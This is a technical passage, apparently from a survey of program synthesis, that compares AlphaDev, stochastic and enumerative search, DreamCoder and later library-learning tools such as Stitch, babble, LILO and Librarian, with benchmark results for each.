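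A routine with more instructions can also be faster. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, wrote one with 18 instructions and found that AlphaDev's took 6–29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. In Ullrich and Hack's test on random lists, however, AlphaDev's routine was slightly faster than Neri's. Such small differences depend on the machine and the test, so a single benchmark can't establish which routine is better.

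Some instructions also take longer to run than others. For a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev found a solution with 29 instructions that took 12% less time than a human-written one with 13. It had replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

### Rewarding measured time

For the variable sorts, Mankowitz and colleagues therefore replaced the length penalty with measured running time. For each measurement, they timed a program on 10,000 random lists. They spread 1,000 measurements over ten machines during training and 100 machines for the final comparison, then used the fifth percentile, the value that only 5% of the measurements fall below. An average would have been less reliable because most disturbances, such as another program interrupting the test, can only make a routine look slower.

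Timing every program this way would have taken too long, so AlphaDev used a second value network, trained to predict running time, and had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The resulting routines took 4%, 5% and 6% less time than the human benchmarks for lists of up to three, four and five numbers. The reductions in length were far larger, reaching 45% for variable sort 5. The published code, Google DeepMind's *AlphaDev* (2023), contains variable sorts with 25, 57 and 80 instructions. All three are longer than the shortest ones AlphaDev found, probably because they come from the experiments that rewarded speed.

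The researchers also translated the fixed-length routines into C++ for the LLVM project's standard library. For sort 5 they chose a routine with 43 instructions over the one with 42, because its C++ version was more efficient. A compiler turns the C++ back into instructions and assigns the registers itself, so an instruction removed from the assembly code may reappear in the compiled code. Marco Gelmi, one of the researchers, submitted the change as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022). A later version of the library, on the source-code website Code Browser, still uses the swap move in sort 3.

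In the library's own benchmarks, Mankowitz and colleagues found that sorting five integers took 59–74% less time than with the old library routines. Most of this gain probably came from removing the old routines' branches, which ordinary sorting networks also avoid. Sorting four integers took 57–70% less time, even though AlphaDev's sort 4 is no shorter than the human benchmark. For lists of about 262,000 integers, the improvement was at most 3%.

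### Stochastic search as a rival

The researchers compared AlphaDev with a stochastic search that edits programs at random, much like Stoke. The search scored each program by its number of errors plus α times its length. The researchers tuned α separately for each task, to values from 0.01 to 5, and gave the search at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

The stochastic search didn't find the shortest routine for any of the fixed sorts when it started from an empty program, and it found no working variable sort. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it found routines as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five numbers, and took less time. Reinforcement learning was therefore unnecessary for these routines, since good sorting programs already existed to start from.

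On the variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs than the stochastic search, even when the search began with a good one. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for the stochastic search. However, AlphaDev's reward included running time, while the stochastic search minimised length, and the researchers only timed its programs at the end. For lists of up to four or five numbers, length was a useless or misleading guide to speed. The experiment shows the value of a network that predicts running time, but a stochastic search could use such a network too.

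### Enumerative search on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack used a search with no learning. It extends partial programs one instruction at a time and runs each on every ordering of the input numbers. If two programs leave the same values in the registers for every ordering, the search keeps only one. It also drops any program that has overwritten every copy of one of the numbers, since no later instruction can recover it.

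The search decides which program to extend next by counting how many different arrangements of the numbers remain. Three numbers start in six possible orders, and a finished routine turns them all into one. In its fastest setting, the search discards every program that leaves more arrangements than the best program one instruction shorter. This can discard the shortest solution, so that setting can't prove that a routine is optimal.

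The table compares how long each method took to find a routine. The figures for the first two methods come from DeepMind's experiments, because Ullrich and Hack couldn't run AlphaDev themselves.

| Numbers sorted | AlphaDev | Stochastic search from a good program | Enumerative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 17.5 hours | about 6 hours | 11 minutes |

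The enumerative search was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev for five numbers and several hundred to several thousand times faster for fewer numbers, even though it ran on a notebook and AlphaDev ran on a cluster. Part of the advantage came from a simpler task, because Ullrich and Hack assume the numbers are already in registers, whereas AlphaDev also had to decide when to load and store them. Their rule for discarding programs also relies on knowledge about sorting, so another kind of program would need a different rule.

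The instruction counts for the enumerative search leave out loads and stores, which AlphaDev's counts include. Sorting n numbers takes n loads and n stores, so the search's routines for three, four and five numbers have 17, 28 and 43 instructions in total, rather than 11, 20 and 33. AlphaDev's have 17, 28 and 42. The enumerative search found its routines much faster, but AlphaDev found a shorter one for five numbers. However, the fastest five-number routine from the enumerative search ran in 8% less time than AlphaDev's.

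Ullrich and Hack used a slower setting that discards no possible solution to check all 19-instruction programs for sorting four numbers. The search took two weeks and found no program that works. The minimum is therefore 20 instructions, or 28 with loads and stores, which explains why AlphaDev couldn't improve on the human sort 4. The size they give for the search space implies that they allowed one spare register. AlphaDev's sort 4 uses two, so the proof may not rule out a shorter routine with more registers.

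The minimum length also depends on which instructions are permitted. Mankowitz and colleagues stated that a brute-force search had proved 17 instructions to be the minimum for sorting three numbers. Neri then produced a 14-instruction routine that uses a loop and a 15-instruction routine that has no branches. The branch-free routine uses other arithmetic instructions and looks up each number's position in a stored table of 24 entries. A reward that counts only instructions would ignore the table, although it holds much of the solution. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum of 17 for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves.

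### How far the results extend

The number of lists needed to check a sorting program exactly grows quickly. Covering every possible order, including ties, takes 13 lists for three numbers, 541 for five and 47,293 for seven. Ordinary sorting networks can be tested on zeros and ones alone, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. Mankowitz and colleagues found that this does not hold for assembly programs in general, and they give a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts every four-element list of zeros and ones but not [4, 3, 2, 1]. They proved that the zero-one test is sufficient if a program's conditional moves meet certain conditions, and they extended AlphaDev to eight numbers by restricting it to such programs. A variant of AlphaDev then saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

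Most software has no complete list of cases to test. The AlphaDev experiment closest to ordinary software produced a routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. The researchers tested it on 80 inputs that cover common uses. AlphaDev's version has 27 instructions instead of 31 and ran about three times as fast, but passing 80 tests can't prove it correct, whereas testing a sort 3 routine on 13 lists is enough to prove that it always sorts correctly.

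The number of possible programs also grows too fast for exhaustive search. Ullrich and Hack count about 10<sup>20</sup> programs of the minimum length for three numbers, 10<sup>40</sup> for four and 10<sup>71</sup> for five, though they did not prove the minimum for five. They searched only for branch-free routines. Reinforcement learning may have more of an advantage on programs with branches, but the evidence from AlphaDev is limited to a few routines of at most 80 instructions, and the only rival method tested on them optimised for length.

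## DreamCoder: learning a language in which solutions are short

The length of a program depends on its language. In the list-reversal task, adding the routines `first` and `rest` cut the solution from twelve steps to six, but a person had to know which routines would help. AlphaDev also worked with a fixed set of instructions. DreamCoder, a system from MIT and other universities, adds routines to its own language. It works on a collection of related tasks and looks for patterns that recur in its solutions. Each pattern it names becomes an abstraction, a new routine in a library that later programs can call.

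*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a program that sorts a list of numbers. DreamCoder started with general operations on lists and had 109 training tasks, each with 15 examples. It first added `filter`, which keeps the items that meet a condition. It used `filter` to write a routine for the largest number in a list, then used that routine to write one for the nth largest. After six rounds of learning, it found a sorting program that takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

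Written with the learned library, this program takes five function calls, and the search found it in less than ten minutes. In the starting language, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. That estimate applies only to this program, and another method of sorting, such as inserting each number into its place, might be shorter in the starting language.

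### Waking, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder learns a library of routines, L, and a recognition model, Q, which is a neural network that predicts which routines will solve a given task. It improves both by repeating three steps, called waking, abstraction and dreaming. In the formulas below, x is a task, p is a program, and P(p | L) is the program's prior probability given the library. P(x | p) is the probability that the program produces the task's examples. For input-output examples, it is 1 if the program gets them all right and 0 otherwise.

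In the waking step, DreamCoder looks for the best program for each task:

p<sub>x</sub> = the program p with the highest P(x | p) × P(p | L)

DreamCoder runs programs on the examples, from most to least probable under Q, until time runs out. The formula then ranks the correct programs by description length. A wrong program scores zero however short it is, so the system can't end up writing empty programs.

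DreamCoder keeps the five best programs for each task, so a slightly longer program can still influence the library if it has more in common with the solutions to other tasks. In the maze experiments of the 1990s, learning only from the shortest solution to one goal slowed the search for the next.

In the abstraction step, the system chooses a new library:

L = the library with the highest P(L) × the product over all tasks of P(x | p) × P(p | L), where p is the best refactoring of p<sub>x</sub>

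A refactoring is a different way of writing the same program. In bits, this means minimising a sum:

cost = bits to describe the library + bits to describe all the programs, rewritten with the library

An empty library contains no code but leaves the programs long. A library that contains every solution as a separate routine reduces each program to a single call, but all the code is then in the library's definitions. The best library usually lies between these extremes and contains routines that several programs share.

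In the dreaming step, the system trains the recognition model:

Q(p | x) ≈ P(p | x, L)

The right-hand side is the posterior. Half of the training material is replays, which are tasks DreamCoder has solved, together with their solutions. The other half is fantasies, which are tasks the system makes up by writing random programs with its library.

New library routines make programs shorter but add options at every step of the search. The recognition model offsets this by giving most options a low probability. A better recognition model also solves more tasks, which gives the abstraction step more programs to compare when it extends the library. A better library in turn produces more realistic fantasies for training the recognition model.

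### What a new routine saves and what it costs

Suppose that DreamCoder's solutions compute an absolute value in five places, each time with a different variable in place of x:

`(if (> x 0) x (- 0 x))`

This notation puts each operation before its inputs. If every operation and every value counts as one node, the fragment has eight nodes. A new routine `abs` shortens each use to `(abs x)`, which has two nodes, so five uses save 5 × 6, or 30 nodes. The definition adds about nine nodes, eight for the fragment and one to mark x as the input, so the net saving is about 21 nodes.

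Two uses of `abs` would be enough to offset the length of its definition. A smaller fragment such as `(+ x 1)` has three nodes, so replacing it with a call saves only one node per use. Its definition adds four, so it must be used at least five times to reduce the total length.

A new routine also adds an option to every choice. With 20 equally likely routines, each choice takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, and with 21 it takes 4.39. If the original programs have 300 nodes in total, `abs` shortens the description from about 1,297 bits (300 × 4.32) to about 1,225 (279 × 4.39). But if they have more than about 1,310 nodes, the extra 0.07 bits per choice add more to the description than the routine removes.

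DreamCoder reduces this overhead by giving each routine its own probability. In a collection of 1,310 nodes, a routine used five times gets a low probability, so each call to it takes about eight bits. The other choices need almost the same number of bits as before, and `abs` saves about 65 bits overall.

The benefit to the search is much greater. Writing out the eight-node fragment takes eight choices among 20 options, or about 26 billion combinations. Calling `abs` takes two choices among 21 options, or 441 combinations.

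The Bayesian formula still requires the designer to choose a weight for length, but the weight now applies to the routines that programs share rather than to single programs. In the revised version of the paper, *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), P(L) falls exponentially with the total number of nodes in the library, at a rate λ that the researchers set. A larger λ gives a smaller library. Each routine also adds a fixed penalty of about 1.4 bits for its probability.

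### Finding patterns that the code doesn't show

Programs that use the same idea may have little code in common. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. In a more readable notation, they are:

`double(l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) + first(l), double(rest(l)))`

`lower(l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) - 1, lower(rest(l)))`

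Here `cons` puts an item at the front of a list. The programs differ only in the item they put there. Cutting out the shared part and leaving a gap for the item isn't enough, because the code that fills the gap refers to `l`, which is defined only inside the function.

The solution is to rewrite the programs first. The expression `first(l) + first(l)` gives the same result as applying the function z → z + z to `first(l)`, and `first(l) - 1` gives the same result as applying z → z − 1. Everything except these small functions is now identical, and the shared part is a routine that applies any function f to every item in a list:

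`map(f, l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(f(first(l)), map(f, rest(l)))`

Programmers call this routine `map`, a basic tool of functional programming. With `map` in the library, the doubling program becomes `map(z → z + z, l)`.

A program has infinitely many refactorings, so DreamCoder considers only those that turn back into the original within a limited number of substitutions, usually three. Each substitution replaces a function's variable with the function's input. Even so, each of the two list programs has about 10<sup>14</sup> such refactorings, and listing them all would take centuries.

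DreamCoder therefore stores them together in a compact data structure called a version space. For example, `5 + 5` can be rewritten as a function of x applied to 5, and each 5 in the function's body can either stay or become x. This gives four possible bodies, `5 + 5`, `5 + x`, `x + 5` and `x + x`. The version space stores them as one addition with a choice between `5` and `x` on each side. Each further independent choice doubles the number of programs but adds only a few nodes, so 47 choices would be enough for 10<sup>14</sup> programs. The version space for the `map` example has about a million nodes, and DreamCoder builds it in minutes.

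The structure also records which parts are equivalent. In `(1 + 1) × (5 + 5)`, rewriting either sum with a routine `double` takes one substitution, so rewriting both would normally take two. Because DreamCoder records each equivalence separately, it can combine them into `double(1) × double(5)` while searching only one step deep. A shallower search matters because the structure grows exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly with the size of the program.

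DreamCoder scores a candidate routine by extracting the smallest version of each program from the structure, counting a call to the routine as one node. Comparing every candidate with every program proved too slow, so DreamCoder uses an approximate search that keeps up to a million promising candidates. It adds the candidate that improves the score most and repeats this until no addition helps.

The method finds only refactorings that come from substitution. It does not use the laws of arithmetic, so it would not match `x + x` with `2 × x`.

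### Training on imagined tasks

A typical collection has 100 to 200 tasks, which are too few to train a large neural network, so DreamCoder also trains on generated tasks called fantasies. To make one, it draws a random program from its library, runs it on inputs from the real tasks, and uses the results as the new task's examples. The program is a correct solution to the new task because it produced those examples.

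The quality of these tasks depends on the library. In the drawing experiments, the random programs at first drew mostly simple line segments. After 20 cycles, they combined learned routines into complex figures that didn't appear in the training tasks.

The random program may be needlessly complicated, for example by adding zero several times. DreamCoder therefore searches for the most probable program that produces the same results and trains the recognition model to predict that one. Its predecessor trained the model on the random programs themselves. Choosing one standard solution for each task avoids wasting the search on many versions of the same program, which was a problem for the Karel network.

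The recognition model outputs a table that gives, for each routine, the probability of using it as a particular input of another routine. The model can therefore make zero unlikely as an input of addition without making it unlikely elsewhere. The network runs once per task, and the search then only looks up probabilities in the table. The networks in earlier sections run again for every character or token, which would slow down a search that tests millions of programs.

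Ellis and colleagues tested these choices in a tiny language with 0, 1 and addition, drawing 500 programs from each version of the model. With the table and the standard solutions, 97.9% of programs grouped their additions to the right, as in 1 + (1 + 1), and 2.5% added zero. With neither, 63.0% grouped them to the right and 37.4% added zero. When the researchers used standard solutions but ignored each routine's place in the program when predicting it, the model learned never to write zero, so it could no longer solve a task whose answer was zero. These figures come from one run, and other runs grouped the additions to the left, which is equally good.

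### Exploration-Compression and EC2

The idea of alternating between search and compression comes from *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013). Its system, Exploration-Compression (EC), listed the most probable programs, chose solutions with many parts in common, and turned repeated parts into routines. EC had no neural network.

They measured a set of programs by the number of different subexpressions it contains. For example, a program can compute the square of 4 by multiplying 4 × 4 or by applying a general squaring function to 4. The first way needs four subexpressions and the second seven. Each further number adds three subexpressions with the multiplication written out and two with the squaring function. With five numbers, the totals are 16 and 15, so the squaring function is the better choice.

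In the main experiment, EC had to find formulas for 1,000 polynomials with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 9 and no power higher than x². It started with 0, 1, addition, multiplication and a few ways of combining functions. Without learning, a search through 150,000 programs solved 27 of the tasks, about 3%. EC searched the same number of programs in 15 rounds of 10,000 and solved nearly all the tasks.

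This success depended on having easy tasks to start with. EC still did well when the researchers removed either the constant formulas or the linear ones, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed both. When they kept only the quadratic formulas whose coefficients were all above 1, EC solved nothing, because none of its first 10,000 programs was correct. EC could also get stuck after a good start. In most of ten runs on logical functions with up to three inputs, it stopped improving after solving about half of the tasks.

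*Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018) presented the next system, EC2, which added the recognition model and a more flexible way of finding routines. EC could reuse only complete expressions, while EC2 could also reuse fragments with gaps. For example, one solution replaced every full stop in a text with a hyphen, and another replaced every hyphen with a comma. EC2 left gaps for the two characters and obtained a routine that replaces any character with any other.

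DreamCoder added refactoring and the new way of training the recognition model. It also works on a random selection of tasks in each cycle instead of all of them, which saves a lot of computing time. On list and text tasks, EC2 needed three cycles with up to 120 minutes per search on 128 processors. DreamCoder needed ten cycles with up to 12 minutes on 64 processors, about a sixth of the computing time.

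### Results on new tasks

For text editing, Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. A typical task is to turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." after seeing examples of the same change to other names.

| System | Time limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder before learning | 10 minutes | 3.7% |
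| DreamCoder after learning | 10 minutes | 79.6% |
| DreamCoder after learning | 1 hour on 8 processors | 84.3% |
| CVC4, the best system in the competition | 1 hour on 8 processors | 82.4% |

Learning raised the number of solved problems from 4 to 86. The average time per solved problem fell from 235 seconds to 40, although the later average includes many harder problems. Under equal time limits, DreamCoder solved only two more problems than CVC4, but CVC4 had a hand-prepared language for each problem, while DreamCoder used the same library for all of them. EC2 had already solved 80 of the 108 problems, so most of the gain over the starting language came before refactoring.

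In two other experiments, DreamCoder wrote programs that control a pen to copy a picture or a simulated hand to copy a tower of blocks. It trained on half of the 160 pictures and half of the 107 towers, and learned to solve nearly 100% of the remaining tasks. In 2020, Ellis and colleagues wrote that no alternative solved more than 60%. In the 2021 version of the paper, they added a comparison with EC2, limited that claim to the variants of DreamCoder without a library or a recognition model, and described the improvement over EC2 as modest.

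The drawing library contained routines for drawing polygons, circles and spirals, and for repeating any drawing around a central point. The tower library contained routines for building arches, walls, pyramids and bridges, each with adjustable dimensions. Some drawing routines were harder to interpret but still useful to the system.

DreamCoder can also learn patterns in text. From five phone numbers, it inferred the pattern `(ddd) ddd-dddd`, where `d` is any digit. Without library learning, it found `.ddd) ddd.dddd`, where the dot is any character, so it also generated strings such as "?773) 726-6866". From the prices $5.70, $3.40, $2.80, $5.40 and $3.70, the full system inferred `$d.d0`, which can't produce $5.75. Bayes' rule favours the fixed zero because allowing any digit there would add about 3.3 bits per example, or 17 bits for all five, without shortening the pattern. A few examples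 can therefore mislead even a system that weighs length and fit correctly.

### Starting from an almost empty language

The researchers also tested whether DreamCoder could learn the basic concepts of a field. For physics, they gave it numerical data from 60 laws and mathematical identities in study guides for school and medical-entrance exams. The starting language had arithmetic and general list operations such as `map`, but no vectors. After eight cycles, the best of five runs had found 56 of the 60 formulas (93.3%), and the average run had found 84.3%. DreamCoder first built routines for adding vectors and computing their lengths and products. It then found a general form for inverse-square laws and used it to express both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

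EC2 solved up to 86.6% of the same tasks and 81.1% on average, so DreamCoder's typical advantage was about three percentage points. The laws were also the training tasks, so the experiment shows that the system can find compact formulas for data it works on repeatedly, but it doesn't measure how well it would do on new laws. The researchers had prepared the data, so the system didn't have to determine what to measure.

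In the most demanding experiment, DreamCoder began with 12 basic operations found in some form in the 1959 version of Lisp, plus a way for functions to call themselves. It solved all 20 tasks, which were exercises from introductory programming courses, in about five days on 64 processors. It first discovered `fold`, which combines the items of a list into one result, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive routines, including `map` and `length`, in terms of these two.

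Refactoring made a clearer difference here than in physics. EC2 built a library of 14 routines that were less general than DreamCoder's 11, and it failed on the harder tasks that combine two lists item by item. DreamCoder ran without its recognition model, because 20 tasks were too few for a network to learn such abstract patterns.

### Removing parts of the system

Ellis and colleagues published the most detailed figures on the separate components for EC2. The table shows the share of new tasks that each version solved. Each curve-fitting task was to find a formula for a set of points.

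| Version | Lists | Text editing | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EC2 | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| Without the recognition model | 79% | 43% | 75% |
| Same, with only complete expressions as routines | 71% | 30% | 62% |
| Recognition model but no new routines | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| Only adjusts the probabilities of existing routines | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| No learning | 37% | 4% | 37% |

With a fixed language, the recognition model helped with text editing but made almost no difference to the other two kinds of task. Once the system could also learn a library, the model added between 9 and 31 percentage points, which is good evidence that the recognition model and library learning work better together. The version that adjusts only probabilities did well on lists but solved no text-editing problems. It resembles the adaptive search from the 1990s, which also left its instructions unchanged.

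To make DreamCoder's list tasks harder, Ellis and colleagues removed 31 test problems that a simple search could solve within ten minutes. They also compared DreamCoder with versions that store every complete solution as a new routine, which separates the benefit of compression from that of memory. In every domain, DreamCoder solved at least as many problems as the best alternative. Its median solve time was 15 seconds. One alternative, a search without learning, had 24 hours per task and could test up to 400 million programs.

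The researchers also measured the depth of the libraries, meaning the number of layers of routines that call other routines. The correlation between depth and the share of tasks solved was 0.79. But each data point is one cycle of one run, and both depth and success tend to rise as a run goes on, so they would be correlated even if depth had no effect. At every depth, systems with a recognition model solved more tasks than systems without one, so a deep library alone doesn't explain the results.

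### How it resembles reinforcement learning

DreamCoder writes programs, runs them to check the results and learns from its own successes, without seeing any human-written solutions. Dechter and colleagues described their problem in terms of a reward of 1 or 0, which gives no information about partial solutions. Of the reinforcement-learning methods covered so far, priority queue training is the most similar to DreamCoder. It trains a network to imitate the ten best programs for one task, while DreamCoder replays the best programs for each of many tasks.

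DreamCoder trains its recognition model by ordinary supervised learning on solutions, so a failed program has no direct effect on the model. It uses no policy gradient, and it never estimates the average reward or changes the network in proportion to a reward. For tasks with input-output examples, a program that is almost right gets no more credit than a random one.

DreamCoder also enumerates programs in order of probability, starting with the most probable, instead of drawing them at random. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most a million programs can have a probability of one in a million or more, so enumeration reaches any such program within a million attempts. Random sampling needs a million attempts on average to find a program with a probability of one in a million, sometimes many more, and it repeatedly generates the most probable programs. But enumeration needs probabilities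 that are fast to compute, which is why the recognition model produces a simple table.

DreamCoder also has a different objective. A reinforcement learner usually has a fixed set of actions and looks for the policy with the highest average reward, while DreamCoder looks for the most probable library given the tasks, which changes the set of actions. Length affects the result through the prior, and a program's length changes whenever the library does. A related idea in reinforcement learning is the option, a sequence of actions that the learner can choose as a single step. Ellis and colleagues use this term for the tower-building routines.

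DreamCoder needs many related tasks, including some that it can solve at the start, because a library is worthwhile only if it is useful in several programs. On a single hard task like AlphaDev's five-number sort, DreamCoder would have no solutions to compress until it had found one. Reinforcement learning with a graded score can learn from partial progress on such a task.

### Limits

For each domain, training DreamCoder usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The Lisp experiment used roughly a year of processor time for 20 beginners' exercises. Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to artificial intelligence, and recommend starting with richer languages. Later systems made the search for routines much faster. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth, 2023) instead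 uses what the recognition model has learned to choose new routines.

People also designed more of DreamCoder by hand than the phrase "learning a language" suggests. For the main list tasks, the starting language included `map` and `fold` as well as tests for square and prime numbers. The researchers chose a type of neural network to suit each domain, such as one designed for images when the task was to copy a drawing. They added separate methods to fill in arbitrary numbers and text, which enumeration can't practically produce.

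The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The tasks must range from easy to hard, and the same routines must be useful throughout. Ellis and colleagues warn that easy list tasks wouldn't help with hard graph problems, because the solutions have too little in common. Preparing a suitable set of tasks may take as much effort as designing a language by hand. In their work on EC2, the researchers expected people to keep designing parts of these languages, at least in fields they understand well.

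All of these systems wrote small programs. A good library makes a solution short, but the search still has to find the right combination of calls. The library contains only functions, while a programmer designing a language would also choose its data types and conventions. Ellis and colleagues describe learning these as a major open problem.

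## Building a library of routines and checking that it is reused

DreamCoder finds new routines slowly because it considers an enormous number of ways to rewrite each program. Later tools find them much faster, and language models have made it possible to build libraries for ordinary Python code. A library is useful only if later programs call its routines, but researchers who counted these calls in two well-known systems found almost none.

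### Finding shared routines quickly

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, presented Stitch, a tool that builds a routine directly instead of rewriting the programs first. It starts with a single gap and fills gaps one at a time with an operation, a value or an input. In their example, three programs contain these expressions:

- `3 + (2 + 4) × 2`
- `3 + 4 × (3 + x)`
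- `3 + x × (2 + 1)`

The partial routine `3 + ?` matches the three whole expressions and the `3 + x` inside the second. If Stitch fills the gap with a multiplication, the resulting `3 + ? × ?` matches only the three whole expressions. Filling a gap can remove matches but never add any. The best routine for these programs is `f(a, b) = 3 + a × b`.

This makes it possible to discard poor candidates early. A call can't save more than the size of the expression it replaces, so the total size of the expressions that match a partial routine is an upper bound on what any completed version can save. For `3 + ?`, the bound is 7 + 7 + 7 + 3, or 24 symbols. If Stitch had already found another routine that saved 30, it could drop `3 + ?` and every routine that begins that way. The bound never rules out the best routine. Once Stitch has found that routine, it rewrites all the programs with it and searches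 again, so later routines can call earlier ones.

Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on the programs from DreamCoder's own experiments. It found each routine in tens of milliseconds, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, and used about a hundredth of the memory. In four of the five domains, its libraries always shortened the programs at least as much as DreamCoder's. On list tasks it sometimes did worse, because it misses many routines that take a function as an input. Running Stitch after a single step of DreamCoder's rewriting largely solved this problem. A version that did this and used DreamCoder's scoring formula took 51 minutes to find all five list functions the researchers were looking for, while DreamCoder needed more than two and a half days.

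The researchers then tried both systems on eight collections of 250 programs for technical drawings and block towers, which averaged 76 to 189 symbols per program. DreamCoder found no routines in these collections, even with hours of computing and 256 GB of memory. Stitch learned up to ten routines from 80% of each collection. On the other 20%, the compression ratio ranged from 2.55 for castles to 11.57 for nuts and bolts, almost the same as on the training programs (2.57 and 12.00). The paper's summary gives Stitch's running times as 0.19 to 60 seconds, while its detailed results give 0.24 to 77 seconds.

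The small drop on unseen programs is good evidence that the routines capture something general about each collection. But the collections' designers deliberately filled them with repeated structures, so ordinary code would probably compress less.

Without the upper bound, Stitch examined 12 to 208 times as many partial routines. In seven of the eight collections, it found the best routine within the first tenth of its search, so someone with a larger collection can stop the search early and lose little.

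### Using equivalences between programs

Stitch compares programs as written, so it would not detect that `2 + 1` and `1 + 3` both add 1 to a number. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user supply equations such as x + y = y + x. It can then turn `1 + 3` into `3 + 1` and find the shared routine x + 1.

A few equations can produce infinitely many equivalent versions of a program. For example, scaling a drawing by 1 leaves it unchanged, so a program can repeat that step any number of times. babble stores all the versions in an e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. Larger expressions refer to these classes rather than to individual members, much as DreamCoder's version spaces share their parts.

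To propose a routine, babble compares two expressions from the outside in. It keeps whatever they have in common and puts a variable wherever they differ. For example, these expressions draw a hexagon and an octagon of twice the scale by repeating one side and turning it each time:

`scale(repeat(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)`

`scale(repeat(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)`

The 6 and the 8 differ in the same way in three places, so one variable covers all of them, and the scale needs another. The result draws any regular polygon at any size:

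`scale(repeat(side(n), n, 2π/n), s)`

This procedure produces the most specific pattern that fits both expressions. A more general pattern would need more inputs at every call.

Cao and colleagues show why the equations matter with three drawing programs that contain 208 nodes in total. The polygon routine reduces them to 72 nodes, including its own definition. Some of the original polygons had a redundant scaling by 1. Removing it shrank the programs to 196 nodes, but a method without equations could then compress them only to 81, because the unscaled polygons no longer matched the pattern. With the equation that scaling by 1 changes nothing, babble again compressed them to 72.

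On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble compressed programs better than DreamCoder did, and adding equations for the domain improved the results further. Bowers and colleagues put babble's speed at 10 to 100 times DreamCoder's but well below Stitch's, so Stitch is the natural tool to try first. babble is more useful when programs express the same idea in different ways and someone can write down the equations that connect them.

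### Letting a language model write the programs and name the routines

A compression tool needs solved tasks to work on, and DreamCoder spends most of its time finding them. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, sped this up with a language model that already knows a good deal about programming. Their system, LILO, repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads the library, some solved tasks and a description of a new task, and writes candidate programs.
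2. A search like DreamCoder's looks for further solutions.
3. Stitch builds a new library from all the solutions, starting from the original language each time, so that poor routines from earlier rounds can disappear.
4. The language model looks at examples of each routine in use and gives it a name and a short description.

The last step was necessary. Stitch gives its routines names such as `fn_42`, and in early experiments routines with these names made the language model worse at solving tasks. Grand and colleagues compare the effect to that of deliberately obscured code.

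One of LILO's text-editing routines matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. The language model named it `vowel_regex`, and later programs used it to define consonants and replace them. To find the same pattern, a search starting from single letters would have 26<sup>5</sup>, or about 12 million, five-letter combinations to go through.

LILO solved more text-editing, drawing and scene-reasoning tasks than a version of DreamCoder that also used the task descriptions. Part of this advantage comes from the prior knowledge of its language model, since language models can solve similar tasks without a library.

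### Refactoring ordinary code

These tools all work on small, specialised languages, whereas ReGAL (2024) builds libraries for Python. It groups programs with similar task descriptions and has a language model move their shared code into helper functions. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues point out in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) that programs for similar problems may share little code. Their system, Librarian, therefore has a language model describe what each program's code does and groups the programs by these descriptions. For each group of three, it retrieves useful functions from the existing library, generates eight possible refactorings and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

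As in DreamCoder, the loss is the combined description length of the library and the rewritten programs. Here a language model determines that length in bits, giving familiar-looking code a high probability and therefore a short description. If a refactored program passes fewer tests than the original, the loss is infinite.

In the experiments, refactorings chosen for a low score on the measure also had fewer tokens and fewer paths through the code, but choosing for fewer tokens or fewer paths did not minimise the score. The measure also agreed best with human preferences within 19 pairs of refactorings, but the four judges were co-authors of the paper.

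Kovačič and colleagues also built MiniCode, a benchmark in which a system receives several programs with their tests and has to write a shared library and rewrite the programs to use it. It measures the share of tests passed and the description length relative to the original code. On collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, the averages were:

| System | Size after refactoring, including the library | Tests passed |
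|---|---|---|
| Librarian with o4-mini | 53% | 90.7% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 83% | 74.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 107% | 82.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 84.4% |

Librarian's compression was 1.6 to 2 times better than that of the two coding agents in the main comparison, but only about 1.5 times better than the newer Claude agent's. Some of its lead may come from choosing the best of eight attempts for each group. Its libraries contained about ten functions, which were called about five times each on average, but 38% were used only once.

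MiniCode also includes whole repositories, some with about 200 lines and others with about 6,500. The coding agents made the code longer in every reported result for these repositories. The small repositories grew to between 1.9 and 9.1 times their original description length, and the large ones to between 1.2 and 1.8 times. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library and imported it, then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them. Kovačič and colleagues didn't run Librarian on the repositories, so its results apply only to short programs.

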